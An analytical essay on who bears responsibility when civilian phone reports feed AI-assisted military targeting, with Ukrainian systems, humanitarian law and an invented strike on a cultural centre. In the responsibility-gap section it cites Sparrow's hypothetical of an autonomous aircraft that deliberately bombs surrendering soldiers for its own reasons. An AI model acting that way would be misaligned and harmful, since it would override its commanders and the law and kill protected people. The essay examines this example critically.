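# Responsibility for strikes that begin with civilian reports and pass through AI

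## What a crowdsourced targeting chain is, and the law and concepts used to judge it

A crowdsourced targeting chain is a sequence from sighting to strike in which members of the public supply some of the information that soldiers use to find the target. On 22 October 2022, for example, several people in southern Ukraine saw a Russian Kalibr cruise missile flying too low for radar to detect, pointed their phones at it and pressed a button in ePPO, a Ukrainian air defence app. The app sent the missile's position and direction to anti-aircraft units, and a crew shot it down with an Igla, a shoulder-fired launcher.

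This was the first reported use of ePPO in combat. Hennadiy Suldin, one of the app's builders and a co-founder of the design group Technari, announced the success on Facebook, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian crowdsourcing app helps destroy first Russian missile* (2022). In Ukrinform's *Ingenious mobile app helps down first Russian missile in Ukraine*, Suldin says that the units had targeting data within a few seconds. At a briefing five days after the event, summarised in Media Center Ukraine's *Close than 200,000 people have already installed the “ePPO” app* (2022), he added that air defence specialists then had four to five minutes to prepare and work out the missile's route. All of this rests on Suldin's word. People probably did report the missile and a crew probably did hit it, but it is harder to establish whether the missile would have got through without the reports.

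A cruise missile in flight is among the easiest targets for such a chain because it carries no civilians and resembles little else in the sky. Targets on the ground are harder. *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* (Peperkamp, 2024) retells a Financial Times account of a Ukrainian civilian who saw a Russian convoy, entered its location in a chatbot created by the security services, and sent a map screenshot along with everything else he knew. Ukrainian forces attacked the convoy half an hour later. In that time, a convoy can drive off and civilian vehicles, such as a line of buses, can take its place.

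### From observer corps to phone apps

Both cases belong to a wider practice that *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) defines by six features: (1) a warring party makes an appeal, (2) the appeal is addressed to civilians, (3) it asks for help with a task connected with the war, (4) each person usually contributes only a little, (5) technology lets contributors take part and coordinate from far away, and (6) they hardly deal with each other directly. The definition also covers volunteer hackers and people who donate online towards weapons, most of whom never help to find a target. The small contributions and the lack of direct contact matter most for questions of responsibility. A reporter (here always a civilian who sends a sighting to armed forces, never a journalist) usually does not know who else has reported or what became of the message.

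Civilians have helped armed forces watch for aircraft before. According to Small Wars Journal's *Citizen Sensors* (2026), Royal Observer Corps volunteers reported the size and height of enemy formations during the Battle of Britain, and similar organisations existed in the United States in the Second World War and the Cold War. Hathaway and colleagues see app users as the modern counterparts of artillery spotters and of civilians who passed on tactical intelligence.

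Phones have made civilian reports faster, more precise and more numerous. One of ePPO's developers says a user's report appears on air defence maps across Ukraine in two to seven seconds. The phone's satellite positioning and compass record the location and bearing, so the user doesn't have to describe them, and AI software turns the marks into a probable route, as Suldin explains in Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app electronic air defense forces app will now notify users*. ePPO had 160,000 verified users in the week after the Kalibr fell. By 2026 it had more than 850,000, and users had sent more than four million reports by December 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. A second Ukrainian service, e-Enemy, collects photographs and locations of Russian troops. When armoured vehicles carrying missile launchers drove into one neighbourhood early in the war, the digital minister, Mykhailo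 Fedorov, said that people in almost every apartment on two streets had sent in a report.

The older observers had also joined a group, whereas a phone user can go from bystander to part of a military operation and back in under a minute, and may not notice. Peperkamp calls this a lower threshold for taking part, and much of the legal difficulty comes from it.

### The basic rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of war and applies equally to the side that started the war and the side defending itself. Its main sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and custom. The rules on choosing targets appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty on wars between States.

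Members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, meaning they have a right to take part in the fighting. Nearly everyone else is a civilian. If soldiers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The International Court of Justice held in a 1996 opinion, cited by Hathaway and colleagues, that distinction binds even States that never ratified the Protocol. A building or vehicle counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the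 circumstances at the time. A school where soldiers slept last month probably does not qualify if they have left for good. If there is doubt about whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is being used for military ones, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Soldiers may not launch an attack if they should expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison depends on what they could expect when they decided to attack, so the death toll alone cannot show whether they violated the rule. An investigator has to reconstruct what the people in the chain knew, or could have found out, before they fired.

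Precautions, under Article 57, are the duties that put the other two principles into practice. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. A reporter does not normally plan or decide upon an attack, and software cannot bear a duty, so the duty to verify falls on people further along the chain. Whether it falls on the operator, who checks and forwards the software's output, depends on how much that person really decides. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is broader because the article does not limit it to particular people. It applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, which the crew can discover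 in the last seconds before a strike.

Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) notes that both Additional Protocols contain this rule, so it applies in civil wars too. Civilians who take a direct part may lawfully be attacked while they do so. They also lack the combatant's right to fight, so a captor may treat them as unprivileged fighters and deny them prisoner-of-war status. Hathaway and colleagues think that someone reporting through ePPO or e-Enemy takes a direct part at least for the moment or two spent opening and using the app, but lawyers disagree sharply about how long the loss of protection lasts.

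### The responsibility gap

All these duties presuppose a person with enough knowledge and control to carry them out. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Matthias argued that learning machines were undermining that assumption. He starts from a common view that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on those facts. This view works well enough for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the device behaves, and the operator takes over both control and responsibility by switching it on. For example, a candle's maker is at fault if the candle explodes, but the user is at fault if they burn down their house with it.

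Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to steer. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle's route depended on data it gathered after landing. Matthias calls cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them, a "responsibility gap". In his account, the programmer has changed from a coder to a "creator of software organisms".

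This argument applies only partly to targeting with a classifier, meaning software that assigns a label such as "military truck" to an image or message. Engineers train a classifier on examples, and nobody can tell in advance how it will label a new picture. But if they freeze it before delivery, it lacks the Mars vehicle's most troublesome property, continued learning in the field. Its makers can also measure how often it errs on test images. Matthias would answer, correctly, that a measured error rate doesn't rule out the next mistake, but people often take responsibility for known risks. He concedes something similar when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

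Three years later Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The AI has its own reasons for the bombing, which doesn't result from a malfunction or a confused order. Prosecutors would charge a human who did this with war crimes, but Sparrow finds nobody they could justly charge here. He argues that the more autonomous the machine is, the less its acts can be attributed to its designers or to the officer who sent it, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. An army could decide to hold the officer responsible anyway, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes this passage as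 the classic statement of the problem.

Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion than Matthias, who thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death. He thinks this is part of respecting the enemy, that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without it. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave no one to blame, but he rules out any weapon that typically has this result.

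Sparrow also grants that human approval of every strike avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term. The chains described here include an approving officer, so his argument does not apply to them directly. It applies more as approval becomes a formality, and he expected the rising tempo of battle to push approval toward that. This explains the interest in meaningful human control, which is human control informed and effective enough for the result to count as people's own. A signature alone does not provide it. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whom software has scored as a fighter, and skips part of it.

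### Many hands

Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for a different difficulty, which is familiar from government offices and large companies. When many people each do a small part of something, it can turn out badly even though none of them knew or controlled enough to answer for the whole. This problem would arise even in a targeting chain that used only telephones and paper, with no learning machines.

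The civilian who sends the report knows what they saw but not what the army will do with the message. The operator sees a point on a map but has not seen the street. The officer with legal authority to approve the attack relies on the operator, and the crew that fires relies on the officer. Most of the control over the attack is therefore held by people who have little first-hand knowledge of the scene.

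Small error rates at each step can add up to a large one for the whole chain. Suppose a chain has five steps, each of which introduces an error one time in twenty, and that the errors are independent and no later step catches them. The chance that a target comes through correctly is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Nearly one strike in four would go wrong, although everyone involved could truthfully say that they were right 95 per cent of the time. Real chains should do better, because later steps exist partly to catch earlier mistakes, but they do worse if each person assumes that somebody else has already checked.

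Software makes this problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. A classifier also involves more people, such as the engineers who chose its training images, and they may never learn that a strike took place.

Still, the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap need different remedies. An organisation can deal with many hands by deciding in advance who must check what and keeping records. Armies have long experience of this, and Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command. That reply is strongest for the officer and the crew, because the reporter is outside the chain of command and the engineers often are too.

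### Four questions

Suppose the convoy in Peperkamp's example had driven off and the shells had hit buses full of evacuees. People would ask who was responsible, and they could mean four different things. The founding papers on the responsibility gap do not separate all four. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, and Sparrow distinguishes both from mere causation but otherwise treats them together too.

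Who caused the harm is a question of fact, and usually many people contributed. Peperkamp observes that a single report is likely to be only one contribution, with other agents and causes between it and the explosion, but that it could also be one without which the attack would not have happened. She concludes that causal contribution is a matter of degree, and that soldiers on a battlefield can hardly measure it. The reporter may well have been a cause of the evacuees' deaths, but that doesn't establish whether the reporter is guilty.

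Criminal guilt is individual, so a prosecutor has to show that a particular person's conduct fits the definition of a crime and that the person had the state of mind the crime requires. If the officer and crew checked carefully and honestly mistook the buses for army trucks, perhaps no one committed a crime. A commander who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates can also be guilty.

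A State is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. If they failed to do what was feasible to verify the target, the State has broken its obligations and may owe reparation, even if every soldier involved is acquitted or never tried.

Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done and how much they cared. People can deserve blame without being legally responsible, and the reverse is also possible. An engineer who delivered a classifier without disclosing that he knew it often mistook buses for troop carriers may deserve considerable blame without having committed a war crime. A frightened man who accurately reported a convoy from his window deserves no blame if the shells landed on something else half an hour later.

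## Mapping the chain: who reports, who sorts, who decides and who fires

These judgments all depend on what information a particular person had at a particular moment, so anyone who wants to judge a strike has to reconstruct the chain first. The simplest way is to record, for each person or program in the chain, what it received, what other information it had, what it decided and what it passed on, with the times. (For a program, the other information is the data it could draw on, and the decision is the output that its rules or training produced.) The investigator then compares each link's output with the next link's input. If a reporter wrote "soldiers went in around five" and the approving officer read "barracks, confirmed", the report lost the time and gained a confirmation somewhere between them, and the investigator can find out where.

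Ukraine's systems are the best documented, but most public information about them comes from ministers and developers, who have more reason to publicise speed and volume than mistakes. Their figures give a rough idea of how large these systems are, but very little information about how often they go wrong.

### From the phone to the army

Civilians send reports to the e-Enemy chatbot (eVorog in Ukrainian) through Diia, the government app they also use to file taxes and renew passports. Diia was on about 70 per cent of Ukraine's smartphones by 2023, and it verifies users' identities. The user uploads a photograph or video and describes what it shows, and the chatbot adds the coordinates, as Hathaway and colleagues describe. The user then receives the reply "Each of your shots in this bot means one less enemy." The same form accepts evidence of killings, looting and damaged homes, which prosecutors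 store for future trials, so one photograph can be used both as evidence in court and to locate a target for artillery.

It is less clear how much the army learns about the sender. Hathaway and colleagues report that a central database stores each user's verified identity. Fedorov, the digital minister, called the information "depersonalized" in an interview summarised in Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot* (2025). Both statements can be true if the names stay in the database and the army receives the reports without them. In that case the ministry could trace a reporter after a bad strike, but an officer could not call the reporter before the strike to ask whether the soldiers were still there. Fedorov also said the login shows that reports come from real Ukrainians, not Russians planting hoaxes. The login does make hoaxes harder, but it cannot confirm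 that the sender saw what they reported.

Reporters may also have deleted their own copies. In 2024 Fedorov asked people in occupied Crimea to report the positions, refuelling points and crews of Russian Bastion missile systems, and then delete the messages and pictures from their phones. This was sensible advice for someone who might meet a Russian patrol, but it may leave investigators with only the government's copy.

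e-Enemy received 663,000 reports in its first three years, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army*. Most came from Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions and from Crimea, and the most common subjects were personnel, strongpoints, tanks, drones and armoured vehicles. A reporter can see a tank but has to infer a strongpoint, perhaps from a few soldiers walking through a door.

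The latest public total appears to be the 674,000 that Fedorov gave in June 2025. Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* describes this as the number of Ukrainians who had used the chatbot, but it is almost certainly the number of reports, since it continues the earlier series. The total had risen by 11,000 in about three months, which fits Fedorov's remark that spring that "hundreds" of reports were arriving each week. The average over the first three years was above 4,000 a week, so most of the reports must have come early in the war.

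A separate Telegram bot, Stop Russian War, belongs to the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU). The SSU's cyber security chief, Ilya Vitiuk, has given an unusually full official account of the whole chain. The service checked messages against its own intelligence, had drone operators verify them, compared them with satellite data and sent the results to artillery units. Vitiuk said that more than 100,000 messages led to several hundred effective hits on large convoys and to the deaths of more than one Russian general. That is less than one hit per hundred messages, probably in part because many people reported the same convoy. Other messages were presumably wrong, late or about targets out of range, but Vitiuk gave no breakdown. The bot also keeps its users anonymous, which protects them but makes it harder to question them afterwards.

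ePPO sends much less. Besides the position and direction, it sends a label, which the user picks from a menu (helicopter, drone, missile, explosion and so on) before pressing the button. The descriptions of the app mention no photograph, so the user does the job that a classifier does elsewhere, and nobody further along can check the label against a picture. They can check it against the sky. The mark on the map supplements radar, according to the office of Ukraine's commander-in-chief, and a crew with a shoulder-fired launcher has to find the missile before it can shoot. Ukraine has released few details of later interceptions, for security reasons, and nothing public shows who gives permission to fire or how long that takes.

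### Griselda: the sorting office

Reports may pass from the phone to the soldier through a fusion system, software that combines them with other data and puts possible targets on a map. Among the makers of such systems, Griselda's have said the most about how theirs works. Griselda's founder, Dmytro Shamrai, campaigned on medical cannabis and drug policy for fifteen years before the full-scale invasion. In *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces* (Lebedeva, 2024), Shamrai says five volunteers began building the system on 5 March 2022.

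The system began as a Telegram bot to which civilians could send information. From the start, people got things wrong, and the Russians sent in false reports, some of them meant to direct Ukrainian fire at civilian targets. To check a report, the team needed to know what had happened at the same place the day before and the week before, whether Russians had ever been there, and whether any other source confirmed it. So the team kept adding sources, and the system now draws on satellite data, aerial reconnaissance, open sources, electronic intelligence and hacked enemy databases as well as reports from civilians on the scene.

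Software, including AI, does part of the processing. An operator then decides whether there is enough confidence that the information is true. Two operators work each shift, the process often takes a few seconds, and Shamrai says a new operator can be trained in a few hours. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* (2023) gives 28 seconds from when information appears in the system to when it is received. It also mentions neural networks and four levels of verification but doesn't explain what the levels are. The operator is presumably one of them. If the other three are programs comparing sources, verification depends heavily on whether they can tell two independent witnesses from one witness and someone repeating that witness's account.

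Shamrai's team faced this problem after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023, when local volunteers asked for help sorting the large number of calls for rescue. Shamrai recalls that fifty messages might be about one person, who might already have left. Duplicate or outdated reports about a barracks can likewise lead to a disastrous strike.

Griselda processed almost 250,000 pieces of information in 2022, and in 2023 the military received about 4,000 targets a week through it. These figures do not show what share of reports the operators reject, because they cover different years and count different things. The number of targets also should not be read as a count of strikes, since some of Griselda's output describes an area in general terms for units that have just moved in.

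An investigator also needs to know where an item went next. Griselda mostly sends its output to DELTA, the military's shared digital map, but Militarnyi reports that it also connects to several other programs, including Kropyva. Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, explains that when a soldier enters enemy coordinates in Kropyva, the program sends them to the nearest available battery with aiming calculations. A planning staff will probably question an item more than a gunner who receives it on a tablet would.

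Shamrai insists that the team has no influence on the military's decisions and does not know what they are. This is a fair description of the decision to fire, but it understates the operator's role. Officers see only the items an operator forwards, and each arrives as something a person has apparently checked. Shamrai doesn't mention another drawback of this arrangement, which is that an operator who forwards a report about a school has no regular way of finding out whether the building was empty or full.

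### What DELTA records

DELTA began in 2016 as a map that volunteers built for soldiers in Donbas. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and by June 2026 it had more than 200,000 users, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). Soldiers use it to see enemy positions, add new ones and plan drone flights.

DELTA is also a large archive. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* explains that the system never deletes data, and that each object on the map has a classification, an image and information about its source, which lets users contact whoever reported it. An investigator should therefore be able to trace a soldier's sighting to a named person, but if a civilian's name was removed when their report passed through e-Enemy, the source may be recorded only as "chatbot".

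Avengers, the AI platform inside DELTA, works as a classifier, finding and labelling enemy equipment in video from drones and fixed cameras. DELTA now carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, far more than people could watch closely. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported that in October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said detection took 2.2 seconds on average and was 70 per cent accurate for individual pieces of equipment. Shmyhal did not say whether the other 30 per cent were missed vehicles, wrong labels or both. The difference matters because a wrongly labelled lorry could endanger the people near it.

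NATO staff are helping to add a model that finds patterns in Russian movements. Talia Beech originally built it to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. The model analyses activity at scale and does not track individuals, so an officer could use it to learn where forces tend to concentrate, but not who is inside a given building tonight.

Public evidence covers only part of the route from a civilian's e-Enemy photograph to a classifier. The Japan Times (2022) reported that even "vetted bystanders" could use DELTA to share details about Russian forces. NV's *Ukrainian military shows its real-time intelligence sharing software* (2023) relayed a Facebook post in which the army's Operational Command North said that DELTA integrates both eVorog (e-Enemy) and Stop Russian War. Bondar writes that DELTA digitises information from informants in occupied territory who use government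 apps and chatbots. Bondar's report links to the NV article, however, so it may well rest on the same Facebook post rather than provide independent confirmation. Still, the command had no obvious reason to invent the connection, and e-Enemy reports very probably reach DELTA's map.

The next step has no such support. Published accounts of Avengers describe it working on video streams, and none mentions e-Enemy photographs. Civilian reports are more likely to reach AI as text. Bondar says that in 2024 developers began adding AI to DELTA for both video and text. CSIS describes a planned tool that would extract the meaning of written messages and turn it into objects on the map. Such a tool could turn a villager's sentence into a military symbol without anyone reading it first, but nothing public shows that it is running on e-Enemy reports.

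The full chain, from civilian report through AI to strike, is documented only in parts. Griselda takes in civilian reports, processes them partly with AI and delivers them to the military, but no public record connects a particular strike to a particular Griselda item. The SSU's account follows the chain as far as the guns but doesn't mention AI. Some strikes have probably involved the whole chain, but anyone investigating a particular strike would have to prove that it did.

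Confirmed hits by Ukrainian drone units rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, or more than 6,600 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). The count covers personnel, vehicles, weapons and shelters, as well as enemy drones shot down. The ministry does not say how the crews found their targets. But at the 2025 rate of hundreds of reports a week, e-Enemy could account for only about 2 per cent of the June hits, even if every report had led to one. Soldiers probably found most of the rest with their own cameras.

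The same system rewards units for results through a programme called ePoints. A drone crew's hit counts once it has been confirmed in DELTA. For missions by ground robots, which carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, DELTA calculates the points automatically after verification, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. By October 2025, when DELTA began to record targets that reconnaissance units detected more than 20 kilometres beyond the line of contact, those units also had incentives. Under this programme, whoever confirms a hit after the explosion also becomes part of the chain. The need for confirmation gives units a reason to keep good records, which helps investigators, but the programme also gives the crew and the confirmer an interest in what is recorded. The ministry's description does not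 cover what happens to the points if a confirmed "shelter" turns out to have held civilians.

### Russia, Israel and Iran

Russia copied the idea once Ukrainian drones began to reach its territory. In late 2023 the government put an app called Radar on its main online portal and asked citizens to report suspicious drones and other emergencies. Radar reportedly works almost exactly like ePPO, but it warns users that knowingly sending false information is a crime, which suggests that the authorities were worried that Ukrainians or Russian pranksters would report drones that did not exist. The route a Radar report takes after the user submits it is not public.

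Russia also wants reports from the other side of the front. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian government body, warned that Russia was expanding a network of Telegram bots that ask Ukrainians for photographs and video of damage done by Russian drones. The bots promise money, according to Ukrinform's *Росія розширює мережу Телеграм-ботів для збирання даних про наслідки атак* (2026). The Center says that the pictures help Russian forces correct later strikes, and that sending them is a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. UNN's *Ворог розширює мережу Telegram-ботів для збору інформації про наслідки ударів по Україні* (2026) carried the same warning, so both articles rely on a single source, which is a party to the war. The claim is still plausible, because an army that has fired at a power station needs to know whether it hit the transformer or the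 car park, and a photograph from the street can show this better than a satellite can through cloud. Neither article shows that anyone has received the money.

A photograph of the damage from one strike can start the chain that leads to another. The sender may be supplying the coordinates of a half-destroyed building, perhaps while rescuers are still inside.

In the 2026 war between Israel and Iran, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, publicly asked people inside Iran for tips. On 6 March its Persian-language Telegram channel, which had about 48,000 subscribers, told them to "Keep sending your field reports", NDTV reported. A week later, a source briefed on Israel's strategy told Reuters that informants in Tehran had supplied the locations of three checkpoints that Israel then struck. According to L'Orient Today's *Israel targets Iranian checkpoints using tip-offs from informants*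 (2026), the source could not say whether these were the same checkpoints that Israel's military had announced hitting. The Jerusalem Post summarised a Wall Street Journal report in which a senior Israeli security official said ordinary Iranians were sending information through Israeli social media accounts, and that the authorities checked it before acting.

The appeal is on the record, but the claim that tips led to strikes comes from unnamed officials. The two accounts also describe the reporters differently. An "informant" may be a recruited agent with a handler and months of training rather than an ordinary Iranian answering a social media post. An investigator would want to know which kind of person reported a given checkpoint. None of these accounts mentions a classifier.

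### People who do not know that they are contributing

Everyone who opens e-Enemy knows roughly what it is for, but other people supply data without knowing it. Griselda takes in material from social networks and the press, so a woman who posts a picture of her street to reassure her sister may help identify a target if a military truck is parked in the background. A Russian clerk who typed a unit's address into a database that someone later hacked has contributed in much the same way.

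Others are deceived about whom they are helping. The SSU (2026) has warned that Russian operatives pose as Ukrainian law enforcement officers and pressure people into arson and other crimes. The warning concerns sabotage, but the same deception would work for obtaining photographs. A man who thinks he is sending the local police a picture of a suspicious van may have no way of knowing that the recipient works for Russian military intelligence.

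Paid piecework can have the same effect without deception. A company may pay people small sums to photograph shop fronts, bridges or phone masts, then sell the pictures to a customer the photographers have never heard of. Image labellers are even further from the battlefield. A classifier learns from pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it. These people may live on another continent, be paid per picture, and not know whether their work will train a parking app or a weapon. But if the menu offers "car", "bus" and "military truck" and no ordinary lorry, they will label some farmers' lorries as military trucks, and the classifier will learn to repeat the mistake.

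The number of people involved in these arrangements, in Ukraine or elsewhere, is hard to estimate. An investigator should at least ask a classifier's supplier where the training pictures came from, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had.

### The cultural centre case

Shamrai explained Griselda with the example of a report that Russian soldiers are using a village's cultural centre as a barracks, with a lot of equipment around it. The case below starts from that situation. Everything else in it is invented, including the systems, and the country is unnamed.

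At ten past five on a Monday afternoon, a woman in an occupied village sees about thirty soldiers carry bedding and ammunition boxes into the cultural centre. Two army trucks stand outside. She accurately reports this through her government's chatbot, which adds the correct location and time. She then posts the same account in the village's Telegram group to warn her neighbours to keep away.

Four people in the group pass the post on to the chatbot before nine that evening. None of them has seen the soldiers, but they write as though they had, partly because the form has a box for "What did you see?" and none for "What did you hear?" They believe what they are reporting and want to help.

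The fusion system forwards any site reported by three different accounts. The third report arrives at 18:25, and the cultural centre joins the operator's queue as a "likely barracks". No one acts on it that night. At about two in the morning, while the woman is asleep, the soldiers load their trucks and leave. Even if she had seen them go, she could not have told the chatbot, which has no button for updating or withdrawing a report.

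At six, families whose own village came under shelling in the night arrive in two old flatbed lorries and move into the hall.

A reconnaissance drone passes over at half past nine and photographs the building. The classifier labels both lorries "military truck", with scores of 0.84 and 0.79. The operator's screen shows "Likely barracks. 5 reports. 2 military trucks." The operator could click once to read the five reports and see when each was sent, the latest at 20:50 the previous evening. The operator forwards the site after twelve seconds without opening them.

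The approving officer receives a shorter version: "Barracks. Five civilian sources. Vehicles confirmed by imagery." It contains no link to the reports and no times. The officer looks at a map, sees no school or hospital nearby, and approves an attack at 09:50.

The drone crew receives the coordinates, the word "barracks" and the approval. For several minutes their camera shows two lorries, a closed door and some washing on a fence, which could belong to soldiers or civilians. They fire at 10:15. There are no soldiers in the building, and the strike kills eleven people from the displaced families.

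Only one person in the chain saw a soldier at the cultural centre, and that was seventeen hours before the strike. Four neighbours, the only people in the chain who lied, claimed to have seen what they had only read about. By the time the site reached the officer, these reports counted as five sources, and a mistake about two lorries counted as confirmation.

The difference between being unable to know something and merely not looking matters for any later judgment. The operator could have found the times of the reports with one click, while the officer would have had to ask for them. For each link in the chain, the table shows what information it had, what it did, and what it could not see.

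| Link | What it had | What it did | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter | Her own view of about thirty soldiers and two trucks at 17:10 | Sent a true report and posted it in the village group | That four others would repeat it; that the soldiers left while she slept; what the army would do |
| Four other reporters | Her post | Sent it in as their own sightings | The building; the effect of adding to the count |
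| Fusion system | Five reports from five accounts, with times | Put the site in the queue after the third | That all five came from one sighting; anything that happened after 20:50 |
| Labellers and engineers | Training pictures and a list of labels, long before the strike | Built the classifier | The village; the lorries; that a strike would take place |
| Classifier | One photograph from 09:30 | Labelled both lorries as military trucks | Who had driven them there; who was indoors |
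| Operator | A summary on a screen, with the reports one click away | Forwarded the site after twelve seconds | The building; whether the reporters had been there; what the officer would decide |
| Approving officer | A one-line summary without times, and a map | Approved the attack | The original reports and their age; the classifier's scores; how briefly the operator had looked |
| Drone crew | Coordinates, the word "barracks", an approval and live video | Fired at 10:15 | The people inside; how little evidence lay behind the word "barracks" |

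## Deciding whether a civilian reporter may lawfully be attacked

A soldier carrying bedding into the cultural centre that Monday who saw a woman across the road typing on her phone could lawfully have shot her only if she was taking a direct part in hostilities at that moment. An army attacking another target near a civilian who is directly participating also does not have to count that person among the expected civilian casualties or take precautions to spare them, as Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, two American specialists in the law of war, note in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022). The people around the woman would keep their protection, so soldiers who shelled her house to stop her would still have to weigh the harm to her children.

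The treaties do not define direct participation in hostilities. Most lawyers start from guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 after a five-year project with outside experts. The guidance does not bind States, and Hathaway and colleagues report that the ICRC gave up on a consensus text when the experts could not agree. But even Schmitt and Biggerstaff, who reject several of the ICRC's conclusions, accept its three-part test. Lawyers disagree mostly about what the parts mean and how long a civilian who meets them may lawfully be attacked.

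### The three-part test

An act has to meet all three conditions.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects from attack. Military harm can be slight and need not involve violence. The ICRC includes clearing the enemy's mines, wiretapping its high command and transmitting tactical targeting information. The harm does not have to happen, as long as one could reasonably expect it when the person acted. The woman's report about thirty soldiers and their ammunition easily meets the threshold. A villager's refusal to tell the soldiers who has been reporting them does not, whatever the reason.

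Schmitt and Biggerstaff think that a report about an incoming missile meets this condition even if others have already reported the missile, or if Ukrainian forces have nothing to shoot it down with. They are probably right about repeated reports, because these can confirm the missile's track. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the word "likely", because a report that nobody can act on is unlikely to harm the enemy.

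Direct causation requires that the act bring about the harm in "one causal step". This requirement excludes people who pay for a war, feed its soldiers or make their weapons, even if the army could not fight without them. An unbroken chain of events linking the act to the harm is not enough. In the ICRC's view, someone who assembles a bomb in a workshop participates only indirectly, unlike the person who plants it.

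The one-step rule alone would protect almost every reporter, since someone else always fires. The ICRC therefore also treats an act as direct participation in hostilities if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that itself causes the harm. Its example is a drone attack, in which one person flies the aircraft, others illuminate the target, collect data or relay orders, and a commander oversees them all. Few would cause any harm on their own, but all take a direct part in hostilities. So do people who identify and mark targets, or who analyse tactical intelligence and pass it to the attacking force.

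Two of the ICRC's examples closely resemble phone reporting. In one, a woman repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover so that she could show the attackers where they were. The experts compared her to a fire control system and based their decision on how important her information was to carrying out a particular operation. In the other, which Hathaway and colleagues quote, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a radio or mobile phone to send targeting intelligence to an attacking air force.

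The remaining condition, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. Refugees who block a road may badly delay an army, but they do not meet this condition because they are only fleeing. The condition depends on the design of the act rather than the person's motives, so a teenager who reports tanks for excitement can lose protection just as a committed patriot can. The ICRC accepts that even children and people acting under threat may lose it.

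The ICRC makes an exception for civilians who defend themselves or others against violence that IHL prohibits, but it probably does not protect ePPO users in general. The ICRC had in mind civilians fighting off soldiers who had come to loot, rape or murder. Helping to bring down a missile heading for a block of flats looks much like defending the residents, but a person who sees a missile pass overhead seldom knows whether it will hit flats or an airbase. An ePPO user could still make a respectable argument for the exception in a town where the enemy had been bombing flats all night.

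International judges have made a similar distinction. In 2008 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Pavle Strugar, a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik. Hathaway and colleagues report that the judges' examples of direct participation included "transmitting military information for the immediate use of a belligerent" and serving as a lookout or observer for armed forces. The judges classed gathering and transmitting military information in general as indirect participation. So a reporter's protection may depend on whether the army will use the information immediately, which someone sending a photograph to a chatbot can't control and doesn't find out.

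### What a fusion system does to causation

In the ICRC's examples, the civilian communicates with the attackers. The woman at the cultural centre communicated with a database, and software, an operator and an officer came between her report and the crew. The number of steps cannot settle whether her contribution was indirect, because the drone attack the ICRC describes involves about as many people. It matters more whether her report was part of a concrete operation that was under way or reasonably likely to follow.

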